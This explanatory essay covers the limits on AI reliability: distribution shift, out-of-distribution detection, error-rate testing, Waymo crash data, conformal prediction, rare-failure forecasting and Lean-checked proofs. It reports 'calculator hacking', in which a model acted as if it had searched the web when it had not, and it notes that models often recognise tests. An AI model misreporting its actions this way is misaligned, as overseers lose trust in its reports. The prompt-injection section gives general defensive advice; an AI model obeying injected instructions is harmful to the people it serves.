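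This is somewhat encouraging for a hospital, but a solver's failures are easier to notice than a language model's. A solver usually runs out of time on a hard formula, while a language model may answer a hard question as quickly and fluently as an easy one. The difference matters less where a computer can check the output, as with the formal proofs that AI systems now write.

### When the mix of inputs changes

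The guarantee of Suzuki and colleagues holds only while inputs arrive in the same proportions as in training, and those proportions can change without anyone intending harm. The invented hospital's system gets 50 of its 500 daily newborn queries wrong, and 50 of the other 9,500. Suppose the hospital opens a newborn unit, and newborn queries rise to 2,500 a day while the total stays at 10,000. If the system's error rate in each group is unchanged, it makes 250 errors about newborns and about 40 about everyone else. The overall error rate rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 35, even though the model and the correct doses haven't changed.

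Statisticians call this *covariate shift*: the inputs change but the rule for correct answers doesn't. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that no input is more than B times as likely in the new setting as in the old one, for some number B. The new error rate then can't exceed B times the old one, because each error becomes at most B times as frequent. Newborn queries became five times as common, so the hospital could have worked out beforehand that its error rate would be at most 5%. If it had never treated newborns, no finite B would exist and it couldn't have calculated a bound this way.

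The method in *Certify or Refuse* uses labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It either certifies a rule for when the system should answer, with a limit on errors, or refuses to certify any rule. It never certifies a rule that passes every query to a person, which is a sensible convention because a vendor could otherwise certify a system that never answers.

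Some changes alter the correct answers but not the queries. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of its tablets, an answer of "two tablets" that used to be correct becomes an overdose. The nurses type the same questions as before, so no statistical test on the queries would reveal the problem. The hospital has to learn about the change from the manufacturer and update the system.

Even a very small change in data collection can affect a model's accuracy. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, cites evidence that this can happen when a new test set is collected by nominally the same process as the old one.

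Systems may not abstain more as conditions become stranger, although it would help if they did. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes tests of image classifiers that can decline to answer. The tests used images with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity, and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. An ideal classifier would decline the cases it would otherwise get wrong. As the test images differed more from the training images, the real classifiers fell further short of this ideal and became "over-confidently wrong".

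One common remedy, temperature scaling, rescales a classifier's confidence scores so that they better match its accuracy on average. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not help the classifiers choose which cases to decline. In a new unit, the hospital's system might pass the wrong 300 queries a day to the pharmacist. These tests used image classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a language model.

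Rare inputs can cause harm even when conditions have not changed. Suppose that one query in 100,000 concerns a particular combination of medicines, and that the system always gets it wrong. The hospital receives such a query about every ten days. These errors add only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, and a test with 1,000 random queries would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, yet about 36 patients a year would be at risk. The proof for the memoriser also allows errors on the rarest inputs, because they add so little to the average. That is valid for a theorem about average error, but a hospital has to look for such cases by their consequences, for example by asking pharmacists which rare mistakes could kill someone.

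### Can a system recognise what it has never seen?

An obvious safeguard is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a person. Flagging these inputs, known as *out-of-distribution detection*, is difficult because the detector learns only from familiar inputs but must recognise unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn to do this well in every situation.

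Their first impossibility theorem depends on overlap, which occurs when the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a query about a first dose of morphine doesn't mention the patient's age. It is familiar if it comes from the adult ward and unfamiliar if it comes from the newborn unit, although the text is identical. The detector should let such queries through if nearly all of them come from the adult ward, and flag them if nearly all come from the newborn unit. The training data contain only adult queries and don't show the proportion, so an algorithm can't learn which policy is better.

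The hospital could remove that overlap by requiring an age in every query. But Fang and colleagues also proved that, under some conditions, learning is impossible even without any overlap. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also scores detectors by how often they rank a familiar input above an unfamiliar one. Impossibility theorems exist for this score too, even though it doesn't depend on the unknown proportion.

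Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. They allowed any type of detector and set no limit on how many examples the algorithm could draw before stopping. Detection can still be impossible, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries around the familiar inputs.

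They found that detection is possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a certain distance apart. Suppose that a detector looks only at body weight, and that every unfamiliar patient differs from every familiar one by more than 10 kg. The method of Garov and Chaudhuri then accepts a patient only if somebody in the records weighs within 10 kg of them. As long as the gap is real, it never accepts an unfamiliar patient. If the adults on record weigh between 40 and 125 kg, it correctly flags a 3 kg newborn. It also flags a 140 kg adult, which is a false alarm that stops once the records include somebody of similar weight.

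A detector based on weight would miss many of the patients who matter, because someone with failing kidneys may weigh as much as someone with healthy ones. The hospital would have to know beforehand which measurements distinguish the dangerous cases. Fang and colleagues likewise found that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ in content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

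Practical detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the test data may be unusually well behaved, and that the theorems concern worst cases while the tests use average ones. If so, a good test score is much stronger evidence that a detector catches plainly strange inputs than that it catches inputs that look almost normal.

A more promising approach is to collect some of the new inputs before answering any. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about structure or permission to abstain. In PQ learning, an algorithm receives old inputs with their correct answers and new inputs without answers. It must make few errors on the new inputs and rarely decline the old ones, however different the two groups are. The guarantee allows it to decline most of the new inputs, so a newborn unit could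 be left with a system that hardly ever answers.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) describes an alternative in which the algorithm may reject the whole new setting if it detects a significant shift. If it accepts, it proves that its error there is nearly as low as possible. That minimum depends on whether one classifier can do well in both the old and new settings. If newborns needed doses that contradicted the adult rules, and the queries didn't mention age, no classifier could do well in both, and the guarantee would be of little use.

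Neither approach contradicts the impossibility theorems, because both give the algorithm a sample of the new inputs, while the detectors that Fang and colleagues study are trained without one. The hospital could do the same by recording a few weeks of queries from the newborn unit while pharmacists answer them, before deciding whether to switch the system on there.

### When someone chooses the inputs to cause a failure

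An attacker looks for the inputs on which a system fails and sends those. A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a million queries may then happen every day. Low average error is no protection against this, and Amer and colleagues express the point as a formula. Let α be the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least loss that such an output causes. Then

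expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

Suppose the shop whose agent pays refunds receives 2,000 complaints a day. One in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, who succeeds one time in ten and takes at least $5,000. The expected loss from fraud is at least 0.001 × 0.1 × $5,000, which is 50 cents per complaint or $1,000 a day. This loss would be the same even if the agent judged every honest complaint perfectly.

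Amer and colleagues stress that the three quantities are assumptions someone must supply, and they are hard to estimate. A shop that has never noticed a fraudster can't conclude that α is zero, because a successful fraud might attract others. The value of σ depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker with a 10% chance at each attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and one who learns from failures should do better.

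The formula still shows that the shop could halve the bound, to $500 a day, by using a better guard that halves σ. A $500 daily limit at the payment service would cap refund losses even if every attack succeeded, and that cap wouldn't depend on estimates of α or σ.

Image classifiers are the best-known example of this problem. In the 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture. Theorists then proved that, for some distributions of images, such weak points are unavoidable. For example, if every possible black-and-white image of 10,000 pixels is equally likely and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, a standard inequality about high-dimensional spaces implies that at least 99% of all images are within about 300 pixel changes, or 3% of the picture, of one it gets wrong.

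This theorem has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem, so it does not prove that 99% accuracy on photographs is worthless against an attacker. It assumes that all images are equally likely, in which case nearly all of them would look like television static. Photographs are a tiny, highly patterned subset, and the inequality need not apply to them. Experiments nonetheless showed that real classifiers are easy to fool, so a classifier's owner would have been wrong to feel safe merely because the theorem's assumption was unrealistic.

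For language models the main concern is *prompt injection*, in which text that a system reads while working contains instructions from an attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which attackers enter database commands through web forms. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

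This is an engineer's judgement about how current models work, not a result derived from a theorem about undecidability. It is more useful for deployment than most of the theorems because it leads to specific advice. David C recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks (σ and λ in the formula). Training a model to prioritise its proper instructions can lower the likelihood. The impact depends on what the system can do, so he puts more weight on ordinary software that limits its actions.

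To set those limits, he endorses the rule that a model reading text from some person should have no more privileges than that person. A shop's agent that reads a stranger's e-mail shouldn't be able to do anything the shop wouldn't let the stranger do directly. He also advises operators to log failed actions, since attackers usually need several attempts, and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

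Other agencies have given similar advice. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published guidance, co-written with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, including the NCSC, that advised organisations to introduce AI agents step by step, confine them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents. This advice rules out giving an agent broad powers on the basis of a low average error rate, though it does not ban unsupervised use.

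### Telling which situation a deployment is in

A deployer can use the following questions to decide whether to plan for attack, changed conditions or typical use. Their order matters because a deployer who starts with the average error rate may never ask about attackers.

1. Can anyone who would gain from a failure influence what the system reads? If so, plan for attack. Assume that some attempt will succeed, and judge the system by the most damage that its permissions allow.
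2. If not, do the inputs differ from those in the test, or have the correct answers changed? If so, conditions have changed and the measured error rate is out of date. Hold back answers to the new types of query until somebody has tested them. If only the proportions have changed, recalculate the error rate from the rate for each group.
3. If neither applies, the deployment is in typical use. The measured error rate is then the right guide, together with a separate search for rare errors that would do grave harm.

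A deployer should ask these questions about each source of inputs separately, and again whenever it adds or changes a source. In the hospital, queries that nurses on the adult ward type themselves are probably typical use, since the nurses have nothing to gain from a wrong dose. Queries from the new unit for newborns fall under changed conditions. If the hospital later lets the system read letters e-mailed from outside, it has to plan for attack, even if every sender so far has been honest.

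## Measuring the error rate, and what testing cannot show

The invented hospital would need a test to arrive at its error rate of 1 in 100, and such tests have limits too.

### From graded answers to an error rate

The hospital first has to decide what counts as an error. Different wordings of the correct dose should all pass, but an answer with the right number and the wrong unit should fail. The hospital should also keep separate counts of abstentions and of errors that could seriously injure someone.

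The hospital then draws queries at random from its records, including nights and weekends, and pharmacists grade the system's answers. If they find 30 errors in 3,000 answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but another 3,000 queries would probably give a slightly different figure. A *95% confidence interval* shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. Its upper end is the error rate at which 30 or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 30 or more would. Here the interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%, or from 70 to 140 wrong answers a day. If many hospitals followed this procedure, at least 95% of the intervals would contain that hospital's true rate.

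Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many graded answers. Estimates for small groups of patients are especially imprecise. About 150 of the 3,000 queries would concern newborns, and 15 errors among them would give an interval of roughly 6% to 16%. A hospital that wants a more precise estimate for newborns should draw a larger, separate sample of those queries.

Graders also make mistakes. If the pharmacists caught every error but wrongly failed 1 correct answer in 200, they would report an error rate of about 1.5% when the true rate was 1%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, their reported rate would be about fifty times too high. Checking every failed answer a second time solves this with little extra work. Errors that the graders miss are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers that passed.

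Before a new model is released, its developer has no record of its use to sample from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Developers' usual tests rely on prompts chosen to be difficult, and models can often recognise them as tests. When asked directly whether a conversation was a test, a detector built from GPT-5.2 said yes for at least 98.9% of conversations from the usual tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

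The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and most were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this miss to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

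Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in 8 of 11 cases. With this accuracy, a hospital could tell whether its error rate is nearer 1% or 0.01%, but not whether it is 1% or 3%.

### What a test without errors shows

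Suppose the pharmacists grade n answers and find no errors at all. The true error rate p may still be above zero, since the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table is based on this rule and on the assumption that a pharmacist needs two minutes to grade an answer.

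| Error rate to rule out | Error-free answers needed | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours, almost 60 working years |

The hospital receives 30,000 queries in three days, but grading the answers would take one pharmacist more than half a year.

Good systems often fail this test. A system that is wrong once in 20,000 answers has half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 answers without an error. A test planned to allow one error needs about 47,000 answers. A vendor that finds one mistake and fixes it can't keep the other 29,999 answers as evidence, because the repair may have broken something else. If the vendor tries many versions and reports only the one that passed, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

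### The limit that safety engineers found in 1993

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates than the hospital does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined requirements of around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. Ten copies running side by side would still need 34,000 years.

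The two NASA engineers start from the same formula as the rule of three. If software receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A flight control program may receive ten inputs a second, so even a tiny p adds up.

They also checked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already removed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Estimates for the six programs they examined ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

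Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that people can test much faster than real time. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take under a year and a half if each trial took a tenth of a second. A dose system partly fits this exception, because a computer can run thousands of queries at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

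Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether other evidence, such as sound engineering practice or an analysis of the system's structure, could make up the difference. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough. They wrote the paper because some safety-critical systems had to meet the billion-hour requirement, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, standard-setters later acknowledged in part 7 of the international safety standard IEC 61508 that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

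A clean record proves little by itself. Suppose that before the test every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible. The chance of no failure in t years is e^(−λt), and the chance of none in 2t years is e^(−2λt). Averaged over all values of λ, the second is half the first. So a system that has run for ten years without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another ten without failing, unless there are other reasons to trust it.

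For most deployers, this statistical limit matters more than the logical ones. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is compatible with a dose system that makes one mistake in a century, but no test the hospital could feasibly run would show that its system is that reliable. The hospital reaches the statistical limit at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which would still mean an error every day. The logical limits matter more when a guard has to judge arbitrary programs, or when attackers can search for its mistakes.

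Proof can sometimes replace testing. We can know that the shop's payment service will enforce its $500 refund limit without testing millions of refunds, provided that the code and hardware work as intended. No comparable proof exists for a language model's advice about doses. But the statistical limit on testing is no special reason to ban AI, since it applies equally to conventional software and to pharmacists.

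### A fallible system with a record: Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars make mistakes and nobody has proved them safe, but they have driven far enough to measure how often they crash. In September 2026 Waymo published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
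| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

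The 95% reduction in serious crashes is a rough estimate. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With only 3 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, so by the rule of three its rate there is probably below 3/67, or 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. It also had none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none by luck, so the Atlanta record is weak evidence so far. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

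An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the difference was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. In the study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each crash description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

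That decision affects the result considerably. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there over a longer period. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, and agrees with Waymo's earlier finding that its cars have especially few crashes at intersections and few that involve no other vehicle.

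Streetsblog considers the average human driver far too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data for a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so their record doesn't cover snowy country lanes. Critics also object that the human injury rate is adjusted upward to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower.

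A more serious limitation is that crash rates count only crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the American road safety regulator began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the behaviour could continue for years without affecting the crash figures until a car hit a child.

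Waymo's record is good evidence that a system which must sometimes err can still operate safely without constant supervision, although the record partly reflects the work of staff who can give the cars extra information remotely in unusual situations. But Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting the cars on the road, and it says it relied on other methods to judge when they were ready. The hospital can be more cautious. It can run its system in the background for a month and compare the system's answers with its pharmacists' answers, without showing the system's answers to the wards.

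### A guarantee from held-out data

Testing measures a system's error rate. *Conformal prediction* starts from a target error rate and calculates how cautious the system must be to meet it. This requires held-out data, meaning queries with known answers that the system was not trained on.

Suppose the system scores each possible dose, with lower scores for doses it rates as more likely, and returns a list of every dose that scores no higher than a cutoff. The hospital takes 999 held-out queries, notes the score of the correct dose for each, and sets the cutoff at the 990th lowest. When a new query arrives, the score of its correct dose is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking of old and new scores. The list therefore contains the correct dose with a probability of at least 990/1,000, or 99%. This works for any model, though a poor model gives longer lists.

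The 99% is an average over possible sets of held-out queries. For a particular set of 999, the true share of lists that omit the correct dose will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

Because a nurse needs one dose rather than a list, the system could answer only when the list contains a single dose and pass other queries to a pharmacist. But the 99% rate isn't guaranteed for the queries it answers. If half of all lists contain a single dose and every miss falls among them, the system is wrong on 2% of its answers.

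Free text has no short list of possible answers, so researchers have adapted the method. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Rubin-Toles and colleagues split a model's solution to a maths problem into separate claims. They removed low-scoring claims and any that depended on them, using held-out problems to set the cutoff. When they aimed for 90% of the shortened solutions to be entirely correct, they kept at least 80% of the original claims. A tutor who checks the work may accept an error in one answer out of ten, but a hospital couldn't.

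The guarantee assumes that new queries are drawn from the same population as the held-out ones. If the hospital opens a newborn unit, that assumption fails and the 99% guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all queries. The hospital's 500 newborn queries a day are 5% of the total, so the system could miss the correct dose for 20% of newborns and still meet its target if it never missed the dose for anyone else.

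Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can offer a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. For example, a patient may have a combination of age, weight and test results so unusual that the held-out data almost certainly contain nobody like them. The correct dose might be 5 mg, 50 mg or anything else, and the held-out data would look the same in each case. To be 99% sure of including the correct dose whatever it is, the method has to include each possible dose at least 99% of the time, so its list would contain almost every dose.

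This theorem is more relevant to the hospital's problem than the diagonal arguments are, because it concerns what anyone can learn about an unusual patient from limited data. The hospital can partly remedy the problem by setting a separate cutoff for each group it names in advance. With 999 held-out newborn queries, the hospital could guarantee 99% for newborns as a group too, though still not for each baby.

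### Scale, and forecasts of rare failures

A failure that happens once in 10 million queries would occur at the hospital about once every three years. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would produce 100 such failures daily. To show beforehand that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million, its developer would need 30 million graded answers without an error. A failure this rare has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation with a million conversations, and Williams and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to appear.

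In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer. These probabilities contain more information than a list of passes and failures, because a test that produces no harmful answers can still show that one query would produce them once in 500 attempts.

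They then looked at the ten riskiest queries in the test. If p is a query's probability of producing a harmful answer, its score is −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that the highest scores should rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast extends this trend from a test of, say, 1,000 queries to a deployment with 100,000.

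The forecasts were fairly good. In tests involving requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the most dangerous query among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings of this kind, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

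Risk can build up over many queries even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 10,000 queries independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The method's main weakness is that nobody knows whether the line stays straight far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues extended it by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. They also assumed that the deployment would receive the same kinds of query as the test. Even the riskiest queries in a small test might give no sign of a rare combination of medicines that the system always gets wrong, if it handles all similar combinations correctly.

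Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures directly with fewer samples. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a given query is to produce a harmful answer, using 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs.

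In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues break a rare event into stages. They run a batch of prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. A hospital could use such a method to compare two models, but not to predict how many wrong doses would occur there.

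### Updating the estimate after release

An operator can keep measuring the error rate once a system is in use. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists grade 100 randomly chosen answers a day and find 60 errors in 9,000 answers over the next three months. Together with the original test, that makes 90 errors in 12,000, or 0.75%, and the interval narrows to between about 0.6% and 0.9%.

Adding the results together makes sense only if the system and its queries have stayed the same. An operator that restarts the count after every software update has little data for each version, while one that never restarts the count may hide a bad update among years of good results. Waymo combines the data from all its software versions because, it says, splitting the data would weaken its statistics. Its estimated reduction in serious crashes has changed only slightly, from 92% after 170 million miles to 94%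 after 220 million and 95% now.

Random checks detect large changes in the rate of common errors. If the hospital's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a month's sample would contain about 60 errors instead of 30, and the pharmacists would notice. But if the rate doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the monthly sample would usually contain no errors before or after the change.

For rare errors the hospital has to rely on staff to report the mistakes they come across, and people don't report everything. IIHS estimates that about half of all car crashes go unreported. Reports may also rise suddenly because staff have become more conscientious, not because the system has become worse. And reports give an error rate only if somebody also counts the queries. Companies that run driverless cars in America must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless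 mileage. IIHS concludes that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

After each release, Williams and colleagues check their forecasts by repeating their measurements on real conversations with the same grading method. They found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions during that time. A rate measured in the first week may therefore be wrong a few months later.

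Jones and colleagues suggest that operators also track the highest failure probability among recent queries. This figure can rise before any harmful answer appears, which would give the operator time to restrict the system or switch it off.

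## Catching errors with checkers, repetition and narrower tasks

A hospital whose system is wrong on 1 query in 100 can lower that rate without changing the model, by adding a way to catch wrong answers or by giving the model a narrower task. A proof about what a model can't do alone doesn't necessarily apply to the larger system. Xu and colleagues exempt a model that gets correct information from outside its training, and a correct check can help in a similar way without supplying new facts.

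Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, and nine out of ten of its attempts are wrong. A program that multiplies the two numbers will reject 79 × 101, which makes 7,979, and accept 83 × 97. If the system releases only answers that pass this check, it never gives wrong factors, though it may need about ten attempts. A diagonal argument could still construct a ground truth other than multiplication that the combined system would get wrong.

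### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces this definition back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each statement meets this definition, so a program can do it even when finding the proof takes genius. Lean is one such program. Its users write the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

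No program can determine in every case whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, so Xu and colleagues expect models to hallucinate about it. But a program can always check whether a given list of steps is a valid proof. A system that checks a model's proofs this way won't present an invalid one as valid, though it will leave some questions unanswered, because rejecting a proof doesn't settle whether the statement follows.

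On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A shortcut gives the determinant with far fewer additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

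The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this the most important result of the year in his field, "for now". Both proofs come with Lean code, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes certifies them considerably beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. Both proofs also use a diagonal argument. So two AI systems produced correct diagonal arguments of their own, despite the theorem that every model errs under some ground truth.

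Such systems still fail on most of the hard problems people give them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The failures do little harm if a checker can pick out the successes. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with any Lean code, and the three papers since retracted over a sign error had none.

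The quality of the check matters a great deal when most attempts are wrong. Let q be the share of attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts. If the check accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f).

If q, the chance that an attempt is right, is 10% and the check is perfect, none of the accepted answers are wrong. If the check lets through just 1% of wrong attempts, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. Retrying until an answer passes also gives the system more chances to produce a wrong answer that the check misses.

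### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false.

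That mistake would probably be caught, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" that writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept a proof of the altered statement, since there are infinitely many primes too.

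Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it. Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

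Even experts make such mistakes fairly often. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months formalising the main results of 50 recent papers by hand, and reviewed every statement in depth. Audits by AI models then revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. By October 2026, contributors to a public repository of 3,604 formal statements had made 511 corrections of this kind.

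Machine-written statements may be worse. *Magenta* (2026) reports that an AI judge rejected 67% of the machine-written statements that Lean had accepted as well formed. The statements covered only 30 competition problems, and the judge may have misjudged some of them. Human judges make mistakes too. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of reviewers accepted at least three statements that Lean later showed to be unfaithful to the original.

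The argument that people read may also differ from the one that Lean checks. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but Astra wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the original argument would have accepted a false factorisation.

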